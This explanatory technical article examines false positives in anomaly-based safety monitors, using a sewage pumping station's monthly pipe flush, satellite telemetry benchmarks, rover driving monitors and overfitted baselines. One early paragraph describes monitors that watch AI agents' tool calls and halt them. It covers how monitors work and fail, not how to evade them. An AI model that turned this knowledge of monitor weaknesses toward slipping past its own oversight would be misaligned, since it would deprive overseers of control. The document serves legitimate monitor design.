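# False positives in anomaly-based safety monitors: when valid operation is flagged as abnormal and the monitor intervenes

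## What an anomaly-based safety monitor does and what counts as a false positive

An anomaly-based safety monitor compares the behaviour of a machine or program with a baseline, which is a model of normal behaviour that engineers fit to recordings of the system in operation. When the two differ, the monitor can intervene by shutting the system down, switching it to a simpler controller or handing control to a human. A false positive is an alarm that goes off while the system is in a valid operating state, meaning a safe state that its designers intend it to be able to enter, even if it rarely does. If the monitor intervenes because of such an alarm, this is called a false intervention.

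Anomaly-based monitors are used on many kinds of systems. Satellite operators run them on telemetry, the measurements spacecraft send to the ground. For factories, *Securing Manufacturing Industrial Control Systems* (McCarthy, Powell and colleagues, 2020), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes commercial anomaly detectors set up on a laboratory robot cell and a simulated chemical plant. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2025) surveys monitors for the neural networks that interpret sensor data in self-driving cars, surgical robots and drones. Intrusion detectors on computer networks compare traffic with a profile of ordinary traffic.

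Anomaly-based monitors have recently been applied to AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by calling external tools, such as a database or a mail program. A monitor can watch these calls. According to *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026), the detector *TraceAegis* (2025) turns recorded runs into graphs and checks each new run against templates learned from them. *TrajAD* (2026) checks an agent periodically while it works and halts it before the next step if the run no longer looks normal, though its model trains on faulty runs as well as normal ones.

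### A pumping station

In a municipal sewage pumping station, sewage flows into an underground tank called the sump. A controller starts a pump when the level reaches a start mark and stops it when the level falls to a lower mark. *Modeling and Physics-Enhanced Fault Detection in Wastewater Pump Stations* (Eshkofti, Sandberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual cycle, in which the pump speeds up gradually, runs at constant speed and slows down again. Sensors record the sump level, the flow, the drive frequency that sets the motor's speed, and the head, which is the pressure difference across the pump expressed in metres of water.

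This station runs steadily, one pump at a time, for 99.5% of the month. Once a month, its operators flush the discharge pipe by running two pumps together for about 3.6 hours, the remaining 0.5% of a 30-day month. A monitor reads the sensors and can shut the pumps down.

The figures are illustrative, but flushing is an ordinary practice. Solids settle in a pipe when sewage moves too slowly. A US Army and Air Force design manual, *TM 5-814-2/AFM 88-11, Vol. 2*, warns of this below 1 foot per second and considers 2.5 to 3.5 feet per second generally enough to lift the solids and carry them away. For small stations, it allows designs that rely on running both pumps manually once a week for long enough to clear the line. Pump Industry's *Innovation optimises sewage pumping* describes another form of flushing at Sydney Water, where an automatic routine draws the sump down to a very low level every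 day so that the pump sucks in the floating crust. EPA (2022), the US environmental regulator, also lists flushing as part of regular maintenance for drinking-water networks.

Eshkofti and colleagues write the head that a pipe requires as H = H_static + kQ², where H_static is the height the sewage must climb, Q is the flow and k measures the pipe's resistance. During a flush, two pumps push more sewage through the same pipe than one would, so both Q and the head rise. Each pump then works against more head and delivers less than it would alone. A clogged pipe affects a pump in the same way because clogging raises k. If a monitor compares head and flow at each pump separately, a flush will therefore shift its readings in the same direction as the blockage the flush is meant to prevent. Total flow distinguishes the two, since it rises in a flush and falls in a clog, but a baseline fitted only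 to steady running covers neither condition.

### From observation to intervention

The monitor starts with an observation, which is one second of sensor readings at the station, or one tool call (sometimes a whole run) for an AI agent. It compares this observation with the baseline, which can be very simple. *Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026), a study of failure detection in self-improving agents, describes a monitor that records the ranges of generic statistics over 20 normal runs of a program and keeps the ranges that also hold in further normal runs. Other baselines predict the next reading from the previous ones. Ferreira and colleagues describe using an autoencoder for camera images. This neural network compresses its input and rebuilds it, and it tends to rebuild an input badly if it is unlike the training images.

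From the comparison comes an anomaly score, a number that says how far the observation lies from the baseline. Where the baseline predicts a value, the score can be the residual, the gap between prediction and measurement, divided by the ordinary spread of such gaps:

score = |measured − predicted| / spread

Suppose the flow in steady running is 40 litres per second with a spread of 1. A reading of 41 scores 1, and a reading of 60 during a flush scores 20. With the alarm threshold set at 5, the monitor ignores the first reading and raises an alarm on the second.

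The monitor then intervenes. Ferreira and colleagues observe that most detection research stops at the alarm, and that the available reactions are fairly crude, such as switching to a simpler controller, handing over to a human driver or applying the emergency brake. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) describes the Simplex architecture, a common arrangement for vehicles and drones in which a monitor supervises a learned controller and a verified safe controller is ready to take over. At the pumping station, the intervention is a shutdown.

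*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends that designers record the following for every monitored condition: the assumption at stake, the signal, the threshold, the response and its deadline, and the person or body with authority to confirm or resolve the event. The last item is easy to leave out, but if the monitor shuts the pumps down before anyone can confirm the alarm, every false positive results in a false intervention.

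### Why not simply write rules?

The older way to monitor a pumping station is to set limits by hand. Eshkofti and colleagues note that alarms in station control systems typically fire when a reading crosses a set limit or the motor loses power. Security software similarly checks for signatures, which are stored patterns that identify known attacks. Both methods detect only problems that somebody anticipated. McCarthy and colleagues give the standard reason for going beyond signatures, which is that nobody knows every threat beforehand, so no collection of signatures can be complete. A monitor that looks for unusual events can detect the traces of an attack or a failing machine without a description of the cause.

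Another, more practical reason is that failures at pumping stations are rare, expensive to stage and often confidential, while recordings of normal operation accumulate by themselves, as Eshkofti and colleagues write. Some rules are also hard to write. Ferreira and colleagues explain that a designer can compare a laser rangefinder's reading directly with the braking distance, but can't write a similar rule for picking out a pedestrian from a camera's raw pixel values.

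The baseline doesn't include the reasons for its limits. An engineer who writes the rule "never more than one pump at a time" can add "except during a flush", but a fitted range includes that exception only if the recordings contained a flush or someone adds it afterwards. The two approaches overlap, because a limit check can use either hand-set limits or limits tuned on data from normal operation, as Lopez, Saez and colleagues (2017) point out in *Categorization of Anomalies in Smart Manufacturing Systems*. Both kinds of limit look the same on the operator's screen, but only the tuned limit is affected by gaps in the recordings.

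A monitor can also be built from known failures. *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (2025) extracts failure patterns from a robot's past runs and supplies them to a model that processes images and text. These patterns are meant to help separate "nominal but rare behavior" from danger, since they contain information about danger that a model of normal behaviour lacks. However, the monitor then depends again on a list of known failures.

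### Unusual and unsafe

Lopez and colleagues define an anomaly as an occurrence that differs from what is standard, normal or expected. They define a fault as an anomaly related to an unwanted situation, such as a malfunction or a loss of quality. For example, an electric motor that overheats but stays within its admissible temperature is an anomaly but not necessarily a fault.

It follows from these definitions that every fault is an anomaly. That is true if "expected" means what a competent engineer expects. It fails if "expected" means close to the baseline, since a fault that was already present in the recordings will look ordinary for ever after. So the two properties vary independently, and the pumping station can supply all four combinations:

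| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Usual** | One pump empties the sump at its ordinary speed. | The discharge pipe leaks sewage into the ground, as it already did during the recordings. |
| **Unusual** | Operators run two pumps for the monthly flush. | Debris jams the pump and the flow collapses. |

A monitor that alarms on everything unusual and nothing else correctly handles steady running and the jammed pump. The leak is a missed hazard, meaning an unsafe state that raises no alarm. The monitor also alarms on the flush, which is unusual but safe.

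*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) makes the same distinction for image classifiers. It separates the inputs that resemble the training data from the inputs that the classifier gets right, which it calls the classifier's scope. The ideal monitor would reject exactly the inputs outside the scope. Many published monitors are instead designed to reject inputs that do not resemble the training data, because their designers assume that the two sets of rejected inputs would be roughly the same. When such a monitor rejects an unfamiliar image that the classifier reads correctly, the rejection is a false positive and reduces availability, the system's readiness to do its job. The monitor can also reduce safety by accepting a familiar-looking image that the classifier misreads.

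Guérin and colleagues add that "unfamiliar" has no clear border. If one gradually brightens a photograph of a cat, there is no clear point at which it stops resembling the training photographs. They conclude that researchers should judge monitors by the errors they catch. This is easy for image classifiers, because labelled pictures are plentiful and mistakes can be counted. Pumping stations have no comparable stock of labelled disasters, which is a large part of the reason their engineers use unusualness as a stand-in for danger.

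An alarm during a flush is a false positive because this monitor can stop the pumps, so its alarm amounts to a claim that the station is in danger when it is not. If the monitor only wrote to a log, it would be fair to say the alarm was no error, since a flush does differ from steady running. *Blind to What They Can Fix* acknowledges that its range-based monitor responds to change whether or not the program fails.

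Whether an alarm is wrong can depend on facts that no sensor records. For example, *European Space Agency Benchmark for Anomaly Detection in Satellite Telemetry* (2024) classifies resets that operators commanded as "rare nominal events" and unexpected, uncommanded resets as anomalies. Similarly, an alarm would be correct if two pumps ran for 3.6 hours with no flush scheduled.

### Noise, broken sensors and rare states

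Some false positives come from measurement noise rather than a rare state. Even during steady operation, a reading occasionally exceeds the threshold by chance. These alarms are brief and scattered, so averaging a few seconds of readings, or waiting for several high scores in a row, removes most of them.

A broken sensor is a different matter, because the reading is false and stays false. Klymenko (2026), in *Distinguishing Process Change, Instrument Fault and Data-Path Corruption in Streaming Telemetry*, names three reasons why a reading can depart from expectation: the process changed, the instrument is failing, or something corrupted the value on its way to the software. Each calls for its own response, and in a single sample they look alike. In simplified form, the reading is

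y = x + b + n

where x is the true quantity, b the instrument's bias and n the noise. If the true sump level jumps by some amount a, then y rises by a. If the level stays put and the bias jumps by a, then y also rises by a, with the same noise around it. No test on y alone can separate the two cases better than chance. One needs outside knowledge, such as how fast the level can physically move. A jump quicker than that must come from the instrument. For slow drifts Klymenko proposes a second sensor that measures the rate of change.

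An alarm from a broken sensor is wrong about the pumps, but it still gives a technician something to repair. During a flush there is nothing to repair, because every instrument works and every reading is true. Averaging does not help, because the high flow lasts for hours and a longer average only makes the departure from the baseline more certain. Even a perfect solution to Klymenko's problem would not distinguish a flush from a jammed pump, because it would correctly report in both cases that the process changed.

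### Counting the errors

Ferreira and colleagues give the usual measures, which carry over to the station directly. The false-positive rate is the share of valid observations that raise an alarm:

false-positive rate = false alarms / all valid observations

Precision is the share of alarms that are correct:

precision = correct alarms / all alarms

The false-negative rate is the share of unsafe observations that the monitor misses. It has to be considered alongside the other two, because a monitor that never raises an alarm has a false-positive rate of zero.

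Suppose the station's monitor alarms throughout every flush and never during steady running. At one reading per second, a 30-day month without faults has 2,592,000 valid readings, of which 12,960 fall during flushes. The false-positive rate is 0.5% overall but 100% within the flushing regime (a regime is a distinct mode of valid operation). If the monitor controls the pumps, the station cannot complete a flush.

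Precision depends heavily on whether alarms are counted by event or by reading. Suppose that alarms are only logged, and that once a year a real blockage lasts a full day and the monitor flags every reading during it. Precision for the year is about 8% by event, with one correct alarm and twelve false ones, and about 36% by reading, with 86,400 correct alarms and 155,520 false ones.

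## Why valid but rare operation is scored as abnormal

The pumping station's monitor alarms on the monthly flush because almost nothing in its training data looked like a flush. Changing the formula for the anomaly score does not remove the problem, because the common formulas, which measure distance, density or error, all tend to give a valid state a higher score the rarer it is in the training data.

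### Distance, density and error

A distance score measures how far an observation lies from the bulk of the training data. For several sensors at once, a usual choice is the Mahalanobis distance, which Nguyen, Rozenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Deployable Satellite Anomaly Detection*, write as

d(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

where x is the set of readings, μ holds the training average of each sensor, and Σ is the matrix of their spreads and correlations. With one sensor, this shrinks to the simple score that gave the flush 20 against an alarm threshold of 5.

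Adding the flush to the recordings helps less than one might expect. Over a full month, flush readings make up 0.5% of the data. They raise the average flow from 40 to 40.1 litres per second and the spread from 1 to about 1.7, so a flush reading of 60 now scores 11.5 and still sets off the alarm. Flushing would have to fill about 3.6% of the month, or 26 hours instead of 3.6, before its score fell to 5. In general, if a regime makes up a share p of the training data, its typical distance score can climb as high as

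√((1 − p) / p)

when the regime lies far enough from everything else. This ceiling depends only on p. It is 14 for a share of 0.5% and 3 for a share of 10%.

Some detectors remove even this small benefit. The Elliptic Envelope, which Nguyen and colleagues tested, estimates the average and spread from the most compact part of the data (90% of it in their set-up) so that outliers cannot distort them. A flush that makes up 0.5% of the data would fall in the remaining 10% and keep a score of about 20, the same as if it had never been recorded.

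A density score reflects how much of the training data lay near the observation or beyond it. ECOD, another detector in the same comparison, works sensor by sensor:

score(x) = −Σ log pⱼ(x)

where pⱼ(x) is the share of training readings on sensor j that lay further out on the same side. In steady running, a typical flow reading has about half of the data beyond it and scores 0.7, using natural logarithms. A typical flush reading has only the upper half of the flush beyond it, which is 0.25% of the month, and scores 6.0. The head rises together with the flow during a flush, so the sum counts the same rare event twice. If the recordings contain no flush at all, the share is zero and the score is infinite unless the software caps it.

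Isolation forests get a similar result by cutting the data at random places and counting how many cuts it takes to separate an observation from the rest. An observation with few neighbours needs few cuts and gets a high anomaly score.

An error score is the difference between the actual readings and a model's forecast or reconstruction of them. Telemanom, a detector from NASA engineers, feeds the last 250 time steps of telemetry into a neural network that forecasts the next 10. Training minimises the model's average squared error over all the recordings, and at the pumping station steady running supplies 199 of every 200 readings. Cutting the squared error on every steady reading by 1 unit therefore lowers the average as much as cutting it on every flush reading by 199. A large enough network can learn both regimes, but it has only a handful of flushes to learn from. A forecaster's alarms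 will also tend to cluster at the start and end of the flush, because after an hour of readings at 60 it may well predict 60 again.

None of these scores measures harm. A partial clog that cuts the flow from 40 to 37 litres per second has a distance score of 3 and goes undetected, while the flush that would clear it scores 20.

Engineers often filter outliers from their training data in case some are unnoticed faults, but this can also remove rare valid operation and make false positives more likely. In *TailedCore*, Jung, Park and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in factory inspection, using training images of many products such as screws, pills and hazelnuts. Some products had as few as one image, and some images of the common products showed unlabelled defects. One existing method, which discards the 15% of image patches that look most like outliers, removed the defects but also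 most of the patches from the rare products. Another, which keeps the most varied patches, kept both the rare products and the defects.

Jung and colleagues avoid this problem by also assuming that a defect changes a small part of an image, while a different product changes the whole image. For each image, they estimate how many others resemble it as a whole, and they restore the patches of the rare products. They also assume that images of rare products are free of defects. The first assumption doesn't help at the pumping station, because a flush and a clog both shift the same few readings.

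### How often a recording misses a regime

So far the flush has at least been in the data. Often it will not be. Suppose a regime appears on any given day with probability p, independently of other days. A recording of n days then misses it with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ

For a regime that occurs about once a month, p is 1/30. A 14-day baseline misses it with probability (29/30)^14, or about 62%, and a 90-day baseline with probability (29/30)^90, or about 5%.

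A real system has more than one rare regime. The pumping station might also run on a backup generator, take in storm water or restart after maintenance. With ten independent regimes that each appear about once a month, a 90-day baseline misses at least one of them about 38% of the time:

1 − (1 − 0.047)^10 ≈ 0.38

Bringing that figure down to 5% takes 156 days of recording. For rarer regimes, the wait soon becomes impractical:

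| Average frequency of the regime | Missed by 14 days | Missed by 90 days | Missed by 365 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once a month | 62% | 5% | under 0.001% |
| Once a year | 96% | 78% | 37% |
| Once in ten years | 99.6% | 98% | 90% |

Even if the regime appears in the baseline, it may appear only once. The monthly regime has about a 15% chance of appearing exactly once in a 90-day baseline. A single 3.6-hour flush would make up 0.17% of the recording, and the next flush would still score about 15 on the distance score above.

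Assuming that days are independent can make the estimated chance of missing a regime too high or too low. If operators flush the pipe on a fixed day each month, a 90-day recording always includes a flush, and the chance that a 14-day recording has none is 53% rather than 62%. Storms are seasonal, so the estimate can be too low for them. Ninety dry summer days may contain no storm flow, even if it is common in winter. Engineers may not notice that a regime is missing from the recording, because it barely changes the monitor's average false-positive rate.

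### Rare nominal events on two satellites

*European Space Agency Benchmark for Anomaly Detection in Satellite Telemetry* makes it possible to check these expectations against real operations. It contains years of telemetry from two anonymised spacecraft. Spacecraft engineers and machine-learning specialists labelled 148 anomalies and 690 "rare nominal events", which are unusual but expected or planned changes such as manoeuvres, resets, calibrations and eclipses. The two missions are very different. Mission 1 has 118 anomalies and 78 rare nominal events, while Mission 2 has 31 anomalies and 613 rare nominal events. (The published totals are each one lower than the sum of these counts.)

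The benchmark tested detectors of all three kinds. GlobalSTD and a classifier based on principal components measure distance. GlobalSTD flags any reading more than 3 or 5 standard deviations from its channel's average. Histograms, nearest neighbours and isolation forests measure how sparse the data are around an observation. Telemanom forecasts the telemetry, and DC-VAE, a type of autoencoder, reconstructs it. The detectors trained on the first half of each mission's data and ran on the second half.

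The main measure combines precision with recall, which is the share of events that the detector flags:

F0.5 = 1.25 × precision × recall / (0.25 × precision + recall)

A perfect detector scores 1. The team explains that the formula gives precision more weight because false alarms are costly to resolve and discourage operators from using the system. The team also lowers a detector's precision if it is in alarm for much of the time when no event is occurring.

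In the main results, flagging a rare nominal event counts as a correct detection, because none of the detectors can explicitly tell such events from anomalies. Scored like this, an isolation forest working on short windows of telemetry reached 0.949 on an 11-channel subset of Mission 2. The team's separate results for anomalies show that it found none of the four real ones in that test. The table compares the share of all labelled events that a detector flagged with the share of anomalies it flagged:

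| Test | Detector | All events flagged | Anomalies flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission 1, 6 channels | Telemanom, pruned | 42% | 86% |
| Mission 2, 11 channels | Telemanom, pruned | 54% | 0% |
| Mission 2, 11 channels | Isolation forest on windows | 94% | 0% |
| Mission 2, all channels | GlobalSTD, 5 deviations | 97% | 17% |
| Mission 2, all channels | Telemanom | 99% | 100% |

On the full set of Mission 2 channels, the test period contains nine real anomalies. GlobalSTD had the best F0.5 score, at 0.241, but it was far better at flagging valid operations than faults. Telemanom flagged the anomalies and practically everything else, even though its inputs included some of the commands sent to the spacecraft. Its precision for anomalies was 0.001. This figure excludes alarms on rare nominal events, so Telemanom also raised many false alarms on ordinary telemetry. The team concludes that no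 detector could accurately identify the nine anomalies among so many rare nominal events. Nine is a small sample, and the team advises caution, but the failure is consistent across very different methods.

Results were better on Mission 1. The pruned version of Telemanom ignores forecast errors below a cutoff that the team chose by hand from the training data. On six channels, it flagged 86% of the anomalies and did not flag most of the rare nominal events. The faults on those channels evidently produced larger errors than the planned operations did. With the same cutoff, the same detector found no anomalies in the Mission 2 subset. Unusual behaviour can therefore be a good indicator of danger on one spacecraft but useless on another, and labelled faults are needed to tell whether it works.

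Work from 2026 has raised scores on this telemetry, but mostly without testing whether systems can tell anomalies from rare nominal events. *A Hierarchical Ensemble Pipeline for Anomaly Detection in ESA Satellite Telemetry* (Allegrini and Pompei, 2026) describes an entry to a public challenge based on Mission 1. The system learns from labelled examples and combines many small models, and the paper reports top-tier results. But the challenge does not separate the two kinds of event, so a high score shows that a system can find outliers, not that it can recognise faults.

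*Structure-Aware Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Spacecraft Telemetry with Adaptive EVT Thresholding* (Alcarria, Sánchez and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that uses no labels and retrains every month on the previous month's telemetry. It scored 0.700 on Mission 1 and 0.698 on Mission 2, while the benchmark's best detectors on all channels had scored 0.061 and 0.241 with a different split of the data. The paper gives one score per mission and compares it with the benchmark's main results, which count a flagged manoeuvre as a success. Of Mission 2's 644 labelled events, 613 are valid operations, so a high score of that kind is weak evidence that the detector finds faults. The detector also flagged about a fifth of Mission 2's normal telemetry. Training on only one month of data may contribute, because an operating regime with a 1/30 chance of occurring on any given day is absent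 from 36% of 30-day months.

Nguyen and colleagues compared detectors that learn from labels with detectors that do not. On all channels of Mission 1, a graph attention network, which uses labels and learns how strongly each channel bears on the others, scored 0.781. ECOD and the Elliptic Envelope, which do not use labels, had precisions of 0.077 and 0.007. Labels help, but the network sorts telemetry into two classes, anomalous and nominal, so a rare nominal event has no class of its own. Nguyen and colleagues also note that labelled anomalies are scarce in real spacecraft operations.

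### Unusual drives that ended safely

In *MARMOT*, an older experiment, Ayerdi, Iriarte and colleagues (2023) compared unusualness and danger more directly, using a small camera-guided rover that drove at up to 0.4 metres per second along tracks marked with coloured tape. One of the monitors they tested was SelfOracle, which trains an autoencoder on the same images as the driving network and scores each new image by how badly the autoencoder rebuilds it. Their own monitor, MarMot, alters the camera image and scores how far the driving network's response differs from the one expected. For example, mirroring the image should mirror the steering command. They set each monitor's threshold 10% above its highest score in seven normal laps.

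On further normal laps, no monitor raised a false alarm more than 10% of the time. Ayerdi and colleagues then introduced disturbances mild enough that the rover still completed its lap. They degraded the images with effects such as fog, blur and noise in 26 runs on each of two tracks, and changed the surroundings in 9 more runs per track, for example with an obstacle, a flashlight or a covered line. On one track, the mirror test raised an alarm in 50% of the degraded-image runs and 22% of the runs with changed surroundings. On the other track, the rates were 8% and 44%.

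SelfOracle raised fewer false alarms. The most sensitive of its four autoencoders alarmed on 6% to 20% of these harmless runs. The other three never did, but they caught at most 10% of the runs in which the rover left the track.

In another set of harmless runs, Ayerdi and colleagues used driving networks they had deliberately mistrained, though not badly enough to send the rover off the track. The mirror test raised alarms on 53% and 23% of these runs. The paper also counts these alarms as false positives, which is debatable because a defective driving network is hardly a valid operating state, and its owner would probably want to know about the defect.

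The thresholds were somewhat arbitrary, so the monitors' ranking of the runs is more informative. Ayerdi and colleagues report a figure that amounts to the chance that a run that ended off the track scored higher than one that ended safely. Guessing gives 0.5. For changed surroundings, the figure ranged from 0.32 to 0.53 for SelfOracle's autoencoders and reached 0.54 and 0.55 for the mirror test. The scores therefore separated dangerous scenes from harmless ones about as well as guessing, or worse. These figures are rough because there were only nine harmless runs per track.

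For the mistrained networks, however, the mirror test scored a perfect 1.0, while the autoencoders scored between 0.28 and 0.53. This is probably because the mirror test tests the driving network itself, whereas an autoencoder only measures how unfamiliar the image is, and a mistrained network can drive off the track even when the image looks normal.

### Identical readings with different causes

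A better score would have helped the rover, but no score can help when valid and abnormal operation look the same in the telemetry, as a commanded and an uncommanded satellite reset may. In the European Space Agency benchmark, four classes of events on Mission 1 contain similar changes in the same channel that are either anomalies or rare nominal events, depending on whether operators had sent a command.

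As with Klymenko's failing instruments, identical readings get identical scores, so no threshold can fall between a valid reset and a faulty one that looks the same. Real readings are noisy and vary from one reset to the next, but the argument also works for probabilities. For any alarm rule that uses only the telemetry,

detection rate − false-positive rate ≤ D

where the detection rate is the share of faulty resets that raise an alarm, and D is the total variation distance between the readings from valid and faulty resets. D is 0 if both kinds of reset produce readings with the same probabilities and 1 if their readings never overlap. When D is 0, a monitor that catches 90% of the faulty resets also alarms on 90% of the valid ones. More training data does not change this, and neither does a larger neural network.

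The monitor's designer must then choose between false alarms and missed faults. If a detector flagged every labelled event on Mission 2 and nothing else, 31 of its 644 alarms, or about 5%, would be correct. Ignoring all of these events would prevent the false alarms but miss every fault.

A commanded reset and an uncommanded one are rarely the same in every channel, so D will often be above 0 in practice. For instance, an uncommanded reset might follow a dip in voltage, which a detector could pick up. But a score based on rarity won't necessarily give weight to that dip. Someone needs labelled examples of both kinds of reset, or an understanding of the spacecraft, to know that it matters. Otherwise, whether the reset was commanded has to be determined from outside the telemetry, for example from the command log.

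### Why new valid behaviour keeps appearing

Somayaji and Forrest (2000), in *Automated Response Using System-Call Delays*, argued that recording a computer for longer cannot capture every valid state in the baseline, because legitimate behaviour keeps changing. Their monitor, pH, learned the patterns of system calls (requests to the operating system) that each program normally makes, and slowed a program down when it departed from them. But people install updates, change settings and use features for the first time, and a full disk can send a program into code that it has never run. A monitor that reacts to novelty will therefore always produce some false positives. For Somayaji and Forrest, this meant that designers should plan for false positives instead of expecting more training to eliminate them.

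By this argument, the number of false positives never reaches zero, but its size depends on how quickly new behaviour becomes rare. If a system has some regimes that occur monthly, some yearly and some once a decade, a year of recording captures the monthly ones but misses most of the once-a-decade ones. Capturing each rarer group takes roughly ten times as long. A pumping station with fixed equipment and a few operators may go through most of its regimes within several years, but a general-purpose computer probably never will, because its users keep adding new ones.

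The argument also applies only to the first appearance of each new behaviour, and most false positives on the satellites would be repeats. The benchmark sorts Mission 2's labelled events into 32 classes, one of which is for anomalies of unknown cause, so the mission's 613 rare nominal events belong to at most 31 classes. The spacecraft engineers who advised the team were willing to accept one false alarm for the first event of each class, but none after that. A detector that could remember a class after seeing it once would cut the false alarms on these events from as many as 613 to at most 31. None of the 20 algorithms that the team considered for the benchmark could explicitly learn rare events in this way.

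## How overfitting to the training baseline raises the false-positive rate

Overfitting can cause false positives even in operating regimes that are well represented in the training recordings. An overfitted baseline matches a particular recording more closely than it matches valid operation in general. The readings in that recording then get anomaly scores that are too low, so a threshold based on those scores is also too low, and the monitor flags some later valid readings as abnormal.

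### Why training scores come out too low

The effect is easiest to calculate for the square of the Mahalanobis distance from the previous section. Suppose a plant has p sensors and a recording holds n readings, all of them independent draws from the same Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. The plant never changes and no regime is missing. An engineer estimates the averages, spreads and correlations from the recording. The readings in the recording then have an average score of

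p(n − 1) / n

and new valid readings have an average score of

p(1 + 1/n)(n − 1) / (n − p − 2)

as long as n is greater than p + 2. The second formula is the mean of a distribution given in *Partial Sliced Inverse Regression for Quality-Relevant Multivariate Statistical Process Monitoring* (2012). If the engineer knew the true averages, spreads and correlations, both scores would average p.

For 50 sensors, the formulas give the two averages below. Under the same assumptions, the last column shows the resulting false-positive rate if the engineer sets the threshold at the 99th percentile of the training scores, expecting a rate of 1%.

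| Readings in the recording | Average score, training readings | Average score, new valid readings | New valid readings above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 49.5 | 104 | about 93% |
| 200 | 49.8 | 67.6 | about 38% |
| 1,000 | 50.0 | 52.7 | about 3% |

The engineer has to estimate 1,275 spreads and correlations from only 100 readings, so some combinations of sensors vary very little in the training data by chance. The baseline treats those combinations as almost fixed and gives a high score to a new reading in which they vary by a normal amount. The average score on the training readings barely changes, so it doesn't reveal the problem. The engineer needs about 570 readings to bring the average score for new readings within 10% of the correct value.

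The usual textbook threshold, which *On Monitoring High-Dimensional Processes with Individual Observations* (2021) describes, comes from the chi-squared distribution. It does not solve this because it treats the estimated averages and spreads as exact. For 50 sensors and a 1% false-positive rate, the threshold is 76.2, but after a recording of 100 readings, about 83% of new valid readings would exceed it. The paper's own method keeps each sensor's spread and ignores the correlations, which lowers the average score of new readings in the example from 104 to 51.5. However, the monitor can then no longer detect an odd combination of ordinary values, such as high flow with low head when a discharge pipe bursts.

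Real readings are rarely independent. At one reading per second, 1,000 readings from the pumping station cover 17 minutes, perhaps only a pump cycle or two, so they contain much less information than the formula assumes. Long recordings can still make this part of the problem small. *Where Does Detection Fail?* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that on SWaT, a water-treatment testbed, a nominal 1% false-positive rate became about 80% for four of five detectors. The SWaT recording is long, so a small sample is unlikely to explain the increase.

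### Lucky and unlucky recordings

Two baseline recordings of the same length can produce monitors with very different false-positive rates. Suppose a monitor flags any reading from a single sensor that is more than three standard deviations from the mean. If it uses the true standard deviation, about one valid reading in 370 raises an alarm. An engineer who estimates the standard deviation from 20 readings will get a value at least 25% too low in about one recording in fifteen. An estimate 25% too low raises the false-positive rate to one valid reading in 41, while one 25% too high lowers it to about one in 5,700.

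Factory statisticians have studied this for control charts, which are plots with alarm limits estimated from a reference sample. *A Review of Measurement System Uncertainty Handoffs Across the Manufacturing Decision Lifecycle* (2026) points out that estimated limits can make early false alarms more likely even as they lengthen the average time to a false alarm. In the example, the average of 41 and 5,700 readings is far above 370, but the plant with the unlucky recording still gets an alarm every 41 readings. The review therefore recommends also asking how many of the possible recordings would give an acceptable monitor.

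For charts that track variability, *Controlling the EWMA S² Control Chart False Alarm Behavior* (2021) recommends a reference sample of at least 100 groups of measurements. It also calculates how far to widen the limits to make up for a small sample, and notes that wider limits make real changes slower to detect.

### Memorising the recording

A more flexible baseline can even memorise individual readings. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018) measured this effect in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, using a monitor for a neural network that recognises traffic signs. For every training image that the network read correctly, the monitor stores which of a selected group of neurons were active. In operation, it raises a warning if the current pattern is not in the store, so it can never raise one on those training images.

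On validation images, the exact version warned about 32.9%, although the network misread only 3.3% of signs. Cheng and colleagues then loosened the monitor by also accepting patterns that differed from a stored one in one, two or three neurons. Their percentages for the stop-sign monitor fit a set of 240 images, which gives these counts:

| Neurons allowed to differ | Images flagged | Flagged and misread | Flagged but read correctly |
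|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79 | 8 | 71 |
| 1 | 36 | 7 | 29 |
| 2 | 17 | 7 | 10 |
| 3 | 11 | 6 | 5 |

Loosening the monitor removed 66 of the 71 false positives but also two of the eight correct warnings. This is a very good tradeoff, though the numbers are small. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (2020) reports a similar result for a vehicle. Its monitor accepts any pattern that a slightly altered training input could produce. This cut false positives from 0.62% to 0.125%, and the monitor still detected abnormal conditions such as darkness, a construction site or ice on the track at roughly the same rate.

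Training for too long can have the same effect as storing exact patterns. In *Robust Anomaly Detection in Images using Adversarial Autoencoders*, Beggel, Pfeiffer and Bischl (2019) trained an autoencoder on handwritten digits for 10,000 passes through the data. Zeros counted as normal, and 5% of the training images were twos, standing in for unnoticed anomalies. The threshold was the 90th percentile of the training errors, so 90% of the training images always passed. As training went on, the share of unseen zeros that passed fell towards 0%.

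Beggel and colleagues attribute this to the twos, which the autoencoder gradually learned to rebuild as well as the zeros. That explains why it could no longer tell the digits apart, but not why unseen zeros failed a threshold that most training zeros passed. Unseen zeros must have had larger errors than training zeros, and overfitting is the likely reason. Stopping training earlier does not fully solve the problem, because after 100 or 1,000 passes the autoencoder had not yet learned to rebuild zeros accurately.

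Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Friend or Foe?*, argue that moderate overfitting is useful. They let a network memorise fine details of defect-free product images, and freeze part of it when the gap between normal and anomalous scores starts to shrink. They report fewer false positives and fewer missed defects. Their theory assumes that scores on normal images become steadier as the network memorises more. This is plausible on a production line, where a fixed camera photographs near-identical products, but less so for a system whose next valid state may look different from earlier ones. Qian and colleagues also use validation data to decide how much overfitting to allow, so they stop before it causes the kind of harm Beggel and colleagues observed.

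### Narrow recordings and accidental rules

A baseline can be too tight even if it hasn't memorised its training recording, because the recording may cover only a narrow range of normal operation. *Towards an anomaly detection pipeline for gravitational waves at the Einstein Telescope* (2025) compares training scores with scores on unseen normal data. This comparison reveals memorisation, but it doesn't reveal a narrow recording if both sets come from the same conditions.

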